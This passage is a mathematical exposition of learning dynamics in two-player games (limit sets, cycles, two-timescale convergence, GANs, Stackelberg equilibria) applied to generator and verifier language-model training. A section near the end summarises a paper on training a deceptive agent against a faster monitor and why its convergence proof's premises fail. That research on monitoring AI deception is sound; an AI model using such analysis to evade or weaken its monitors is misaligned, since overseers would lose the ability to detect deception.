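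Now suppose the hoop lies flat in a current that runs clockwise everywhere except at two still points. An undisturbed bead drifts to the next still point and stops. But a tiny jump past each still point lets it continue, so the whole hoop is internally chain transitive. A training run with this structure could repeatedly appear to converge, stay put for a long time, and then move on.

The theorem rules out more in some games than in others. In a potential game, the shared function rises along every path that isn't at rest. A path with tiny jumps then cannot return to a lower value, so under mild conditions only stationary points qualify. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) relies on a general form of this argument. But in the circling game J₁ = −xy, J₂ = xy, every circle around the equilibrium qualifies, so the theorem excludes nothing.

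Mertikopoulos and colleagues accordingly treat the theorem as describing what learning can do in the long run, not as guaranteeing equilibrium. They cite a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that if each player's updates ignore the other players' payoffs, no learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Circling with shrinking and constant steps

The circling game shows that tracking the differential equation can guarantee very little. With simultaneous updates and step sizes ηₙ = 1/n, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + ηₙ². Over an infinite run, these factors multiply to sinh(π)/π, or about 3.68, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.9, mostly in the first few steps.

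The players never stop circling, because the step sizes sum to infinity, but each lap takes far longer than the last. The first lap ends near step 400, the second near step 212,000, and the third near step 114 million. The players are no nearer to the equilibrium than when they started, but an engineer who looked only at the size of the updates would conclude that the run had converged.

If the noise has variance σ² and the run starts at distance r from the equilibrium, the expected squared distance tends to 3.68r² + 2.68σ². Noise therefore makes even a run that starts exactly at the equilibrium drift away from it.

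With a constant step of 0.1 and no noise, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Other update rules have the same limiting equation but behave differently. In alternating training, the second player updates using the first player's new parameters. In the extra-gradient method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original position.

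| Update rule, without noise | Step size | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | 1/t | Levels off at about 1.9 times the start |
| Both players at once | 0.1 | About 145 times the start after 1,000 steps |
| Alternating | 0.1 | Varies by about 5%, for ever |
| Extra-gradient | 1/t | Levels off at about 0.74 times the start |
| Extra-gradient | 0.1 | About 0.7% of the start after 1,000 steps |

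Hsieh and colleagues describe noise-free extra-gradient as spiralling into the equilibrium of this game, which is true with a constant step size. With steps of 1/t, the inward pull at each step is proportional to the square of the step size. These squares have a finite sum, so the players end up on a smaller circle around the equilibrium instead of reaching it.

Averaging the parameters doesn't reliably solve the problem either. With simultaneous updates and steps of 1/t, the plain average of all the iterates also keeps circling the equilibrium, at about 71% of the iterates' radius, because the recent part of the run contains most of the steps. Weighting each iterate by its step size makes the average converge to the equilibrium, but the distance shrinks only like 1/log t. With a constant step of 0.1, the average after 1,000 steps is about 1.45 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting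 point.

### Attractors with no stationary point

The circling game is a borderline case, since almost any small change to it would break the perfect circles. One might hope that a slight change would usually send learning to the equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues show that it can instead create a cycle that attracts. Their example, converted to maximisation, is

J₂ = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), J₁ = −J₂,

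with a small positive ε. Player 1's gradient is −y and player 2's is x + ε(y − y³). The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴), since the xy terms cancel as before. Around a circle of radius h, the average of y² is h²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3h⁴/8. The two are equal when h² = 4/3. Inside that radius the players drift outwards, and outside it they drift inwards, so for small ε they end up on a cycle of radius about 1.15.

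The only stationary point is the origin, which the cycle surrounds. The origin repels nearby trajectories, and it isn't a local Nash equilibrium because player 2 is at a minimum of its own objective there. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium, and learning approaches a set in which both players' parameters keep changing.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that once a run starts near an attractor of this kind, it converges to the attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough. The proof covers simultaneous and alternating gradient steps, the extra-gradient method and a cheaper variant of it that reuses old gradients. All of them share one limiting equation, so an improvement designed for the exact circling game need not help in a slightly different one. (Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the gradients and isn't covered.)

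In simulations with a constant step of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, gradient and extra-gradient updates also stayed close to the cycle. A rough calculation without noise gives radii of about 1.21 for gradient updates and 1.10 for extra-gradient updates. The radii differ because the finite steps push gradient updates outwards and extra-gradient updates inwards.

A second example has a stationary point that does attract, near x = 0.08, y = 0.41. A repelling cycle surrounds it, and an attracting cycle surrounds both. In the smooth motion, runs that start outside the repelling cycle never reach the point. Noise can also push nearby runs outside that cycle. Hsieh and colleagues present the point as a desirable solution that existing methods are unlikely to find. However, player 2's second derivative there is about +0.37, so player 2 is at a local minimum of its own objective. Like the origin of the spiralling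 game, the point is an attractor but not a Nash equilibrium.

Both examples have one parameter per player and objectives chosen to produce cycles. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. The examples do show that updates can track the differential equation without converging to a stationary point, so any proof of convergence must use some further property of the game.

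### Where noisy learning does reach an equilibrium

Mertikopoulos and colleagues identify one such property, variational stability. A point z* is variationally stable if v(z)·(z − z*) < 0 for every other z near it, which means that the vector field at z has a component pointing towards z*. If learning starts close enough to z* and the steps are small enough, it converges to z* with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the inequality holds for every z other than z*, learning converges to z* from any starting point with probability 1.

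The proof uses a measure of distance from z*, which the vector field reduces on average and the noise sometimes increases. The probability that accumulated noise ever pushes the run out of the neighbourhood is at most a constant times Σ ηₙ²σ², so halving every step size cuts this bound to a quarter. If the run stays inside, the inward drift eventually outweighs the remaining errors.

A stationary point is variationally stable if w·Jw < 0 for every nonzero displacement w, where J is the game Jacobian at that point. With one parameter per player, this requires a and d to be negative and ad to exceed ((b + c)/2)². In a zero-sum game b + c = 0, so every strict local Nash equilibrium meets this condition and attracts both noisy learning and smooth motion. In a general-sum game an equilibrium may not meet it, as in the shared-objective example, where a = d = −1 and b = c = 2.

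For games given by a payoff table, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a similar local result for exponential weights, a method that makes options with higher accumulated payoffs more likely. The result is about strict equilibria, where each player's choice is its only best response. The table with the careful or guessing generator has no strict equilibrium, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The local theorem of Hsieh and colleagues covers more points, including every stationary point where all eigenvalues of the game Jacobian have negative real parts. It therefore also applies to attractors that aren't equilibria, such as the origin of the spiralling game.

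### How language-model training departs from the premises

**Smooth gradients.** The proof needs a bound on how fast the vector field changes, because that bound limits how quickly the curve and the exact solution can separate. A network with smooth activation functions satisfies this bound on any bounded set of weights. Clipping, a common safeguard in policy-gradient training, can violate it. One form of clipping drops an answer from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, so the update can jump at that threshold.

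A version of the theory allows jumps of this kind by replacing the single direction of motion at a jump with a set of possible directions. According to *Ergodic Properties of weak Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories for Set-valued Dynamical Systems* (2011), Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin extended the limit-set theorem to such systems in 2005. *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics with application to simulation* (2026) extends it further, to systems that combine smooth motion with sudden changes of state. This extension might cover a run that periodically replaces its reference model.

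**Bounded parameters.** If the parameters grow without limit, there may be no limit set to describe. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) therefore restricts the theorem to runs that stay bounded. Language model training can violate this condition, because if objecting is always right in some situation, the verifier gains by raising its log-odds of objecting for ever. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent one-player example. The player chooses x = e^s, with payoff −x, and updates s. Then s falls without limit while x converges to its best value, 0. The theorem can describe this convergence only if we restate it in terms of the behaviour x rather than the parameter s.

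A sufficient condition for boundedness is that, outside some bounded region, the vector field never points away from a fixed reference point. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can meet this condition. With plain gradient steps, decay of strength λ and gradients no larger than G, the decay is stronger than the gradient at any distance beyond G/λ from zero. But the decay also moves the stationary points, so the run no longer follows the dynamics of the original game.

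The premise of **zero-mean noise** lets the errors cancel within a window. The plain policy gradient satisfies it when answers are sampled from the current models, but not when they come from older versions, which gave each answer a different probability. Weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this, but a few large ratios can then dominate the update. Clipping the ratios reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

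Clipping the gradient itself can be worse. Suppose a gradient estimate is +10 one time in ten, after a rare success, and −1 otherwise. Its average is +0.1. Clipping it to between −1 and 1 changes the average to −0.8, so the average update points the wrong way. Smaller steps don't fix this, since the error recurs at every step.

**Summable bias.** The usual condition on the bias is that Σ ηₙ‖bₙ‖ is finite. A bias that tends to zero is enough for tracking alone, and the finite sum helps keep the parameters bounded. Stale samples can meet the condition when the steps shrink. If the samples are at most k updates old, the model has moved by an amount proportional to kηₙ since it produced them, so the bias is of the same order and its weighted sum behaves like Σ ηₙ². By the same argument, alternating updates have the same limiting equation as simultaneous ones. With a constant step, the bias stays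 proportional to the step.

Group normalisation, as in GRPO, creates a bias that doesn't fade. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p. The gradient of its average reward is ∇p. In a large group the standard deviation of the rewards is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average normalised update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

This matters when a change improves the model's accuracy on one question but reduces it on another. Suppose the model gets two equally common questions right 99% and 50% of the time. A change that raises the first rate by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the second by 0.4 reduces the average reward, but the normalised update favours it because it weights the first question about five times as heavily. The theory can still describe such a run if the vector field uses the modified objective, but any equilibrium it finds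 then belongs to a game with different rewards.

The effect of other small, lasting biases depends on which point the players are near. Mazumdar and colleagues note that a slight bias doesn't change the basic behaviour near a non-degenerate equilibrium. If the equilibrium is attracting, the bias shifts the point where training settles by about −J⁻¹b. Near a point that the players would otherwise circle, a tiny bias can determine whether they spiral in or out.

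**Repeated visits.** A player learns nothing about a decision it never reaches, so the theory requires training to keep reaching every branch of the game indefinitely. In the tax-form game, the generator practises keeping or revising a draft only after the verifier objects. Yu and colleagues sample the verifier's actions at temperature 0.2, which raises the odds between two options to the fifth power, and then keep only the most likely options that together reach 90% probability. If the decision comes down to one token, a verifier that gives silence 61% probability and objecting 39% before these adjustments never objects to that draft. The verifier still learns, because training scores both of its options, but the generator gets no practice at revising it. The convergence result then applies only to the branches that training continues to reach.

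**Step sizes.** The steps must have an infinite sum, so that the clock never stops. With steps of 1/t², the players in the circling game would turn through less than a quarter of a lap in total. The squared steps must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Mertikopoulos and colleagues relax this second condition for tracking the differential equation when large noise is rare. For example, if the noise has a bounded fourth moment, a finite sum of cubed steps is enough. Their result assumes bounded gradients, which the circling game lacks, and steps of 1/√t would make the players' distance from the center of that game grow like √t.

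In any actual training run, the step sizes add up to a finite number. Yu and colleagues train for up to 30 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so each trainable weight moves by roughly 0.0003 at most in total. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't guarantee a finite run will reach a Nash equilibrium. Many other runs lower the learning rate to zero over a fixed number of steps, so their updates shrink whether or not the models are near a stationary point.

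### What survives with constant steps

With a constant step η, the squared steps no longer have a finite sum, but updates with a small η still follow the differential equation closely over a fixed stretch of time. In the circling game with simultaneous updates, the distance from the equilibrium grows over 100 units of time by a factor of 145 at η = 0.1, by 65% at 0.01 and by 5% at 0.001. Covering that time takes 10,000 updates at 0.01 and 100,000 at 0.001.

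Near an attracting point, a run with a constant step size and noise hovers around the point instead of converging to it. For a single parameter that the gradient pulls back with strength 1, the long-run variance is ησ²/(2 − η). The typical distance from the point is 0.23σ at η = 0.1 and 0.022σ at η = 0.001, so cutting the learning rate a hundredfold brings the run only about ten times closer.

Rotation sets a further limit. If the Jacobian has an eigenvalue −α ± iω, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared size of that component by 1 − 2ηα + η²(α² + ω²), which is below 1 only if

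η < 2α/(α² + ω²).

With an inward pull of α = 0.04 and a rotation of ω = 1, the step size must stay below about 0.08 to keep the players from spiralling outwards. A step size of 0.1 is too large, even though solutions of the differential equation move towards the equilibrium. In the exact circling game, α is zero and the players spiral outwards at any constant step size.

*Recursive algorithms, urn processes and chaining number of chain recurrent sets* (1998) shows that, under suitable conditions, the long-run distribution of such runs tends to concentrate on part of the chain-transitive attractors, namely the points to which the smooth motion keeps returning, together with their limits. For the flat hoop in the current, these are the two still points, so with small constant steps the bead would spend nearly all its time near them and only occasionally go round. In the example with the attracting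 cycle, these points make up the cycle. A run with constant steps can also leave an attractor if the noise is large enough, although the wait typically becomes very long as the step shrinks.

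## What changes when one player learns faster

In many two-player runs, engineers deliberately make one player learn faster. In GANs, for example, they often give the discriminator a higher learning rate or several updates for each generator update. The timescale ratio τ is the second player's learning rate divided by the first's. Changing τ doesn't move the stationary points, because a zero gradient stays zero at any learning rate, but it can change which of them are attracting.

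### The two-timescale theorem

Vivek Borkar proved the basic result in 1997. Player 1 is slow and player 2 is fast, and each follows its own noisy gradient with its own step sizes:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(∂J₁/∂x + noise), yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ(∂J₂/∂y + noise).

Both players' step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and aₙ/bₙ must tend to zero, so the timescale ratio bₙ/aₙ grows without limit. Step sizes of aₙ = 1/n and bₙ = 1/n^0.6 meet these conditions. Suppose each player's clock advances by its step size at every update. Starting from step 1,000, the fast clock advances about 19 units while the slow clock advances one. Starting from step 1,000,000, the fast clock advances about 309 units for one unit of the slow clock.

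Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem and the intuition behind it. On the fast player's clock, the slow player is "quasi-static", so player 2 follows

dy/dt = ∂J₂/∂y(x, y), with x held fixed.

Suppose that for every x this motion leads from any starting point to a single point r(x), and that r(x) never changes faster than some constant times the change in x. On the slow player's clock, player 2 is then always close to r(x), so player 1 follows

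dx/dt = ∂J₁/∂x(x, r(x)).

If this second motion also leads from any starting point to a single point x*, the pair (xₙ, yₙ) converges to (x*, r(x*)) with probability 1, provided that the gradients are smooth, the noise has zero mean and controlled variance, and the parameters stay bounded.

The point r(x) is player 2's best response to x. With x fixed, following the gradient of J₂ in y never lowers J₂, and every path converges to r(x), so no other y gives a higher J₂.

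The scheme approximates a nested loop in which an engineer trains the verifier to convergence before each generator update. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out the advantage that the slow player can keep updating without waiting for the inner loop to finish.

### Does GAN training reach a local Nash equilibrium?

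Heusel and colleagues applied the theorem to GANs, with the generator as the slow player and the discriminator as the fast one. They make five assumptions:

1. Both gradients are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit on how fast they change. This rules out networks with the common ReLU activation.
2. The step sizes shrink as in Borkar's theorem, and the generator's become negligible next to the discriminator's.
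3. The gradient noise averages zero and has bounded variance.
4. For each fixed generator, the discriminator's motion has a local attractor r(x) that changes smoothly with x. The generator's motion along r(x) also has a local attractor.
5. The parameters stay bounded.

The fourth assumption requires only local attractors, whereas Borkar required global ones. Heusel and colleagues take this weaker condition from later work by Karmakar and Bhatnagar. It makes the result local too, because a run has to enter the right region and stay there. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay to satisfy the last two assumptions, and they don't require the game to be zero-sum.

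From these assumptions they conclude that training converges to a "stationary local Nash equilibrium". Their reason is that both players end at attractors where their gradients are zero. A small zero-sum game shows that this doesn't follow:

J₁ = x²/2 − 2xy + y²/2, J₂ = −J₁.

Player 2's gradient is 2x − y, so y converges to r(x) = 2x when x is fixed. Player 1's gradient is x − 2y, which becomes −3x when y = 2x, so x converges to zero from any starting point. If the step sizes and noise meet the assumptions about them, the game meets all five assumptions and training converges to the origin. But the origin isn't a local Nash equilibrium. With y held at zero, J₁ = x²/2, so player 1 is at the minimum of its objective and would gain from any change to x alone.

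The convergence theorem is sound, and the mistake lies in how Heusel and colleagues interpret the limit. In explaining the fourth assumption, they write that the generator must converge to a minimum of its loss "for this fixed discriminator minimum". In the equation, however, the discriminator's optimum moves with the generator. In the notation of the game Jacobian, with one parameter per player, the generator's motion settles if

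a − bc/d < 0,

while a strict Nash equilibrium requires a < 0. In the example a is 1 and bc/d is 4, so the generator settles although a is positive.

In a zero-sum game, a − bc/d < 0 is the leader's curvature condition for a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example, the origin is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with player 1 as the leader, because J₁(x, 2x) = −3x²/2. The title would therefore be defensible if it claimed convergence to a local Stackelberg equilibrium for zero-sum GANs without flat directions. Claiming convergence to a local Nash equilibrium would also require assuming that the generator's own objective curves downwards at the limit.

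Some later papers avoid the problem by weakening the definition of a local Nash equilibrium. In *Conjugate Gradient Method for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Naganuma and Iiduka (2022) call any pair of settings at which both gradients are zero a stationary local Nash equilibrium. This makes the claim true, but the definition also includes points where a player is at its worst nearby setting.

Heusel and colleagues found that separate learning rates improved GANs on four image datasets and a text benchmark. That is a good reason to use separate rates, but sample quality doesn't show whether the networks converged or, if they did, to what kind of point.

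### How large the ratio has to be

Borkar's theorem requires the ratio of player 2's learning rate to player 1's to grow without bound, but most training runs keep it fixed. In the example, a fixed ratio τ gives a game Jacobian with rows (1, −2) and (2τ, −τ). Its determinant, 3τ, is always positive, and its trace is 1 − τ, so the origin attracts exactly when τ > 1. Player 1's own curvature pushes player 1 away from the origin at rate 1, and player 2 has to respond quickly enough to overcome this.

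Finite step sizes make the requirement stricter. If both players update simultaneously and player 2's learning rate is 0.1, the origin attracts only when τ > 1.3.

| Timescale ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Distance from the origin, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.73i | Doubles about every 47 updates |
| 1.1 | −0.05 ± 1.82i | Doubles about every 77 updates |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 2.40i | Halves about every 39 updates |
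| 20 | −4 and −15 | Halves about every 34 updates |
| 200 | −3.06 and −196 | Halves about every 450 updates |

A very large ratio of player 2's learning rate to player 1's slows training. Player 2's learning rate can't rise much before its steps overshoot, so the engineer has to raise the ratio by lowering player 1's.

A faster second player can also remove a false attractor. In the spiralling game, J₁ = −x² − 2xy − y²/2 and J₂ = −J₁, the origin is a minimum of player 2's own objective, and player 1's reaction keeps player 2 there. When player 2 learns τ times as fast as player 1, the Jacobian has rows (−2, −2) and (2τ, τ), so its determinant is 2τ and its trace is τ − 2. If τ exceeds 2, the origin repels because player 2 moves away from its minimum faster than player 1 can correct.

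That origin is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with player 2 as the leader, so it is stable only while player 2 learns fairly slowly. The learning rates therefore help determine which player becomes the leader. Speeding up the verifier favours points where the generator does well given that the verifier adapts.

Strict local Nash equilibria of zero-sum games attract at every ratio τ of the players' learning rates. If the equilibrium is at zero and we measure the distance from it by |x|² + |y|²/τ, the terms that couple the two players cancel in the distance's rate of change, as they did with equal learning rates. The remaining terms come from each player's own negative curvature, so the distance shrinks near the equilibrium.

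Let τ be the follower's learning rate divided by the leader's. With one parameter per player, a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium becomes an attractor once τ exceeds a/|d|, where a is the leader's upward curvature and |d| is the follower's downward curvature. If the follower is a verifier whose objective is nearly flat around its best response, say |d| = 0.001 with a = 1, τ has to exceed 1,000.

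Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, prove that for any fixed ratio of the fast player's learning rate to the slow player's, some zero-sum game has a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium that doesn't attract, and another has an attractor that isn't a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with either player as leader. As the ratio tends to infinity, the attracting points become exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria with the slow player as leader, except possibly for points where the fast player's Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

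Jin and colleagues also argue that Stackelberg equilibria are the better target. In adversarial training, for example, an engineer chooses a classifier and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it, so the order of moves is part of the problem's definition.

Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite ratio is enough. In a zero-sum game, each strict local Stackelberg equilibrium attracts whenever τ is above some finite τ*, and any other attractor of the equal-rate dynamics stops attracting above some finite ratio. (Both results exclude certain degenerate points.) One of their examples has two parameters per player and three stationary points: two strict Nash equilibria and a false attractor. The Nash equilibria attract at every ratio, but the third point stops attracting once τ exceeds 2.

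Their result extends to noisy gradients, provided the noise averages zero and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Both players can then use the same schedule of shrinking steps, with player 2's steps multiplied by a constant. Fiez and Ratliff prefer this to Borkar's growing ratio of step sizes, which they say tends to work badly in practice because the discriminator gets so far ahead that the generator's gradient vanishes and progress stalls.

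Using the theorem to choose a learning rate is much harder. Fiez and Ratliff obtain τ* from the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' parameter counts, or 10¹⁸ for two models with a billion parameters each. The calculation also needs the second derivatives at an equilibrium the engineer hasn't found yet.

The excluded degenerate points matter too, because a language model's objective is exactly flat in some directions. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) find in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods can converge to local Stackelberg equilibria in the non-degenerate case but often fail in general. Flat directions that come from rescaling weights may be harmless, since moving along them doesn't change the model's output, but a proof would have to show this. A verifier's reward can also be flat in directions that do change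 the model's output.

Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with a penalty on the size of the discriminator's gradient. They judged the images by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A faster discriminator could improve both performance and stability, and the best ratio of learning rates depended on the strength of the penalty. Their theory predicts that the equilibrium of such a GAN is an attractor at every ratio if the generator can match the data and some further conditions hold. Even then, the ratio could affect the speed of training, so the experiments don't show that a faster discriminator steered the networks away from false attractors.

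### Several best responses

A higher ratio doesn't always stop cycles, as Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge. The game from the previous section with J₂ = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4) and J₁ = −J₂ has an attracting cycle at every ratio. Speeding up player 2 turns the game's equations into those of a van der Pol oscillator, which has an attracting cycle for every positive value of its parameter.

At a large ratio, the cycle takes a different form. When x is near zero, player 2 has two local maxima, one at positive y and one at negative y. Player 2 stays near one while player 1 slowly drifts, until that maximum disappears and player 2 jumps to the other. Player 1 then drifts back, and the cycle repeats. In a training run, this might look like a verifier whose policy is stable for a long time and then changes abruptly.

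Borkar's 1997 theorem doesn't cover this game because the fast player has no unique r(x). Borkar's 2024 paper treats the general case, in which the fast player may cycle or have several resting places. The slow player then responds to a long-run average of the fast player's behaviour. For example, if a verifier keeps alternating between strict and lenient judgments, the generator learns against a mixture of the two. Often more than one average is possible, so the slow player's equation has a set of possible directions at each point. The 2024 theorem confines the slow player to the internally chain transitive sets of that motion. Borkar leaves open which average arises in a noisy run.

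Even when the fast player settles, its response may be only locally best. Jin and colleagues use the game J₂ = 0.2xy − cos y, J₁ = −J₂, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The best commitment for player 1 is x = 0, where player 2 has two equally good responses, y = π and y = −π, and player 1 gets −1. But if player 2 is near π, player 1's gradient is about −0.63, so x falls to −1 while y follows to about 2.94. Player 1 now gets about −0.39, which looks like an improvement. However, player 2 could lower player 1's payoff to about −1.65 by switching to y = −3.34, and gradient learning never makes that switch.

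Researchers can prove more when the fast player's objective is concave, because every local maximum is then global. In *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) study zero-sum games of this kind. They bound the number of gradient evaluations that two-timescale learning needs to reach an approximate stationary point of the slow player's payoff against a best response. Such a point needn't be a Nash equilibrium.

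With noisy gradients and smooth objectives, the bound grows like 1/ε⁴ if the fast player's objective is strongly concave and 1/ε⁸ if it is concave but not strongly so, where ε is the allowed error. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16 in the first case and 256 in the second. A verifier's average reward is concave in its output probabilities but generally not in the weights of a neural network.

### What Adam adds

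Heusel and colleagues also extended their result to Adam, the optimiser they used in their experiments. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. The first average acts as momentum, and Heusel and colleagues show that under certain conditions Adam follows the equation of a heavy ball rolling with friction. For a player that maximises J, the equation is

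d²z/dt² + a(t) dz/dt = ∇J(z),

where a(t) is the friction. Friction steadily drains the ball's energy, which is the basis of their convergence argument.

The argument assumes stationary second moments, meaning that each parameter's average squared gradient stays the same throughout training. This is doubtful for a language model that is learning. With GRPO, for example, the squared gradients shrink as the generator gets better at answering its questions, because groups of all-correct answers give no training signal. The theorem also uses the full gradient of one fixed objective, and averaging factors that approach 1 as the step sizes shrink, whereas engineers normally keep those factors constant.

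In a game, dividing by the typical gradient size also changes the timescale ratio. Say an engineer gives the verifier five times the generator's learning rate, but the verifier's gradients are typically ten times as large. After Adam's division, the verifier's effective learning rate is half the generator's. In the example that needs τ > 1, the players would leave the equilibrium even though the nominal ratio is 5.

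Momentum can also destabilise a point that attracts without it. If the game Jacobian has eigenvalues −α ± iω, the heavy-ball motion decays only if a²α > ω², where a is the friction. A single objective has no rotation, so ω is zero and any positive friction is enough. In the τ = 2 row of the table, however, the friction must exceed about 3.4, and the friction in the equation of Heusel and colleagues shrinks towards zero. At τ = 20 the eigenvalues are real, so any positive friction is enough again. Fiez and Ratliff observe that the eigenvalues at a zero-sum Stackelberg equilibrium become real above some finite ratio, and suggest that this may explain why a faster discriminator and momentum work well together in GANs.

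### General-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a slow player that follows its own gradient ends up maximising its payoff against a player that adapts. The full effect of x on J₁(x, r(x)) is

∂J₁/∂x + (∂J₁/∂y) · r′(x),

where the second term is the effect that works through the other player's response. At a best response ∂J₂/∂y is zero, and since J₁ = −J₂, so is ∂J₁/∂y. The second term vanishes, and the slow player loses nothing by ignoring it. In a general-sum game it usually doesn't vanish.

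Suppose x is the generator's level of care and y is the verifier's level of trust, with

J₁ = 2y − x²/2, J₂ = −(y − x)²/2.

The generator's payoff rises with the verifier's trust, y, and falls as its own care, x, increases from 0. The verifier does best when y = x. In two-timescale learning, the generator follows its own gradient, −x, to x = 0, where y and the generator's payoff are also 0. If the generator committed to x = 2, the verifier would move to y = 2 and the generator's payoff would be 2. The generator's gradient doesn't reflect this gain because it treats y as fixed. Learning therefore reaches a Nash equilibrium that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

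It can also reach a point that is neither. Take the earlier zero-sum example and change the payoffs to

J₁ = x²/2 − 2xy + y², J₂ = 2xy − y²/2.

The gradients are the same as before, x − 2y and 2x − y, so training behaves the same way and still converges to the origin when player 2 is fast enough. But if player 1 moves from the origin to x and player 2 doesn't respond, player 1 gains x²/2. If player 2 responds with y = 2x, player 1 gets x²/2 − 4x² + 4x², which is again x²/2. The origin is therefore a minimum of player 1's payoff whether or not player 2 responds. This game is covered by Heusel and colleagues' theorem, which allows the two losses to be unrelated.

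Some Nash equilibria are unstable whatever the learning rates. In the shared-objective game J₁ = J₂ = −x²/2 − y²/2 + 2xy, the determinant of the Jacobian at the origin is −3τ. This is negative for every ratio τ, so the origin is always a saddle point.

A slow player could instead follow the full derivative, including the term for the fast player's response, which ordinary policy gradient leaves out. That term contains r′(x), which with more than one parameter involves the inverse of the fast player's Hessian, and this takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large model.

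### A language-model agent and a faster monitor

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., November 2026) applies Borkar's theorem to a pair of language models, an agent and a monitor. The agent carries out a task, and the monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and writes a report on whether the agent was deceptive. A third model, which doesn't learn, scores the report.

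The monitor maximises its average score V, and the agent maximises its task reward R minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The game is general-sum because the monitor's objective does not include R. Both models learn by policy gradient. The monitor weights the gradient of its report's log-probability by V, and the agent weights the gradients of its actions' log-probabilities by R − λV. The agent's step size becomes negligible compared with the monitor's.

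Li and colleagues prove that the parameters converge with probability 1 to what they call a subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the monitor writes a highest-scoring report after every possible record, including those the agent never produces, and the agent's policy is a best response to that monitor. Both conditions compare a player's policy with all its alternatives, so this equilibrium is stronger than a local Nash equilibrium.

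Besides the usual conditions on step sizes, smoothness, noise and boundedness, the theorem has two demanding premises. The first is that some finite setting of the monitor's parameters is optimal after every record, and some finite setting of the agent's parameters is optimal against that monitor. The second is that the solutions of each of the two limiting equations converge to a single point wherever they start.

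Together these premises remove the difficulty with general-sum games. A monitor that writes the best report after every record is optimal whatever the agent does, so the monitor's learning must lead to that single setting for every agent. The monitor's best response r(x) is then constant, and r′(x) is zero. Once the monitor has settled, the agent faces a fixed objective, and the game reduces to two ordinary optimisation problems solved one after the other.

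Ordinary language models satisfy neither premise. With finite parameters, a softmax gives every possible report some probability, so the monitor can't put all its probability on the best reports unless all reports score the same. Its parameters instead grow without limit, as a verifier's do when objecting is always right. The second premise fails because rescaling weights creates flat directions, so learning can't lead from every starting point to the same point. A version of the theorem about approximately optimal behaviour might avoid both problems, but Li and colleagues don't prove one.

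Li and colleagues' training procedure also differs from the one the theorem assumes. Both models have the same learning rate, and the monitor gets several updates for each agent update, so the ratio of their learning speeds doesn't grow. The agent learns by GRPO, whose average step isn't the plain policy gradient. Li and colleagues describe convergence in practice as an open problem.

### When the samples depend on the current policy

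Borkar's 1997 conditions allow the sample distribution to change with the players' policies, as long as each update is correct on average for the current parameters. That condition fails when samples carry over from one update to the next. For example, if an agent keeps acting in the same environment while it learns, the state of the environment depends on what earlier policies did.

Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026) analyse this case in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. Their samples come from a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The slow player's current parameters determine the chain's transition probabilities. They prove that the fast player tracks its moving target and that, under a further stability condition, the slow player converges with probability 1.

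They also bound how fast the players' errors shrink. With suitable step sizes, both errors shrink almost as fast as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of updates, so halving them takes roughly eight times as many updates. In an actor-critic application, the critic's error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), and the actor's shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks roughly like 1/n.

The fast player's average update must be a contraction, bringing any two parameter settings closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A critic that estimates discounted future rewards can meet this condition because discounting shrinks its errors. A verifier that follows its gradient would need an objective that has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere, which a neural network can't be expected to have. The analysis also assumes a finite number of states and confines the slow player's parameters to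 a bounded region.

Mahadevan and colleagues prove that both players' parameters stay bounded, rather than assuming or enforcing it. They first show that the fast player's parameters can't grow much larger than the largest values the slow player's have reached so far. Convergence then follows from boundedness. However, their Markov chain has one fixed long-run distribution, so the result suits learning from data generated by another policy, but not a generator and verifier that learn from their own current outputs. The result also requires each limiting equation to have a single global attractor. They can verify these conditions for their main application, a method for estimating values with linear functions.

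## A convergence analysis for a generator and a verifier scored against known answers

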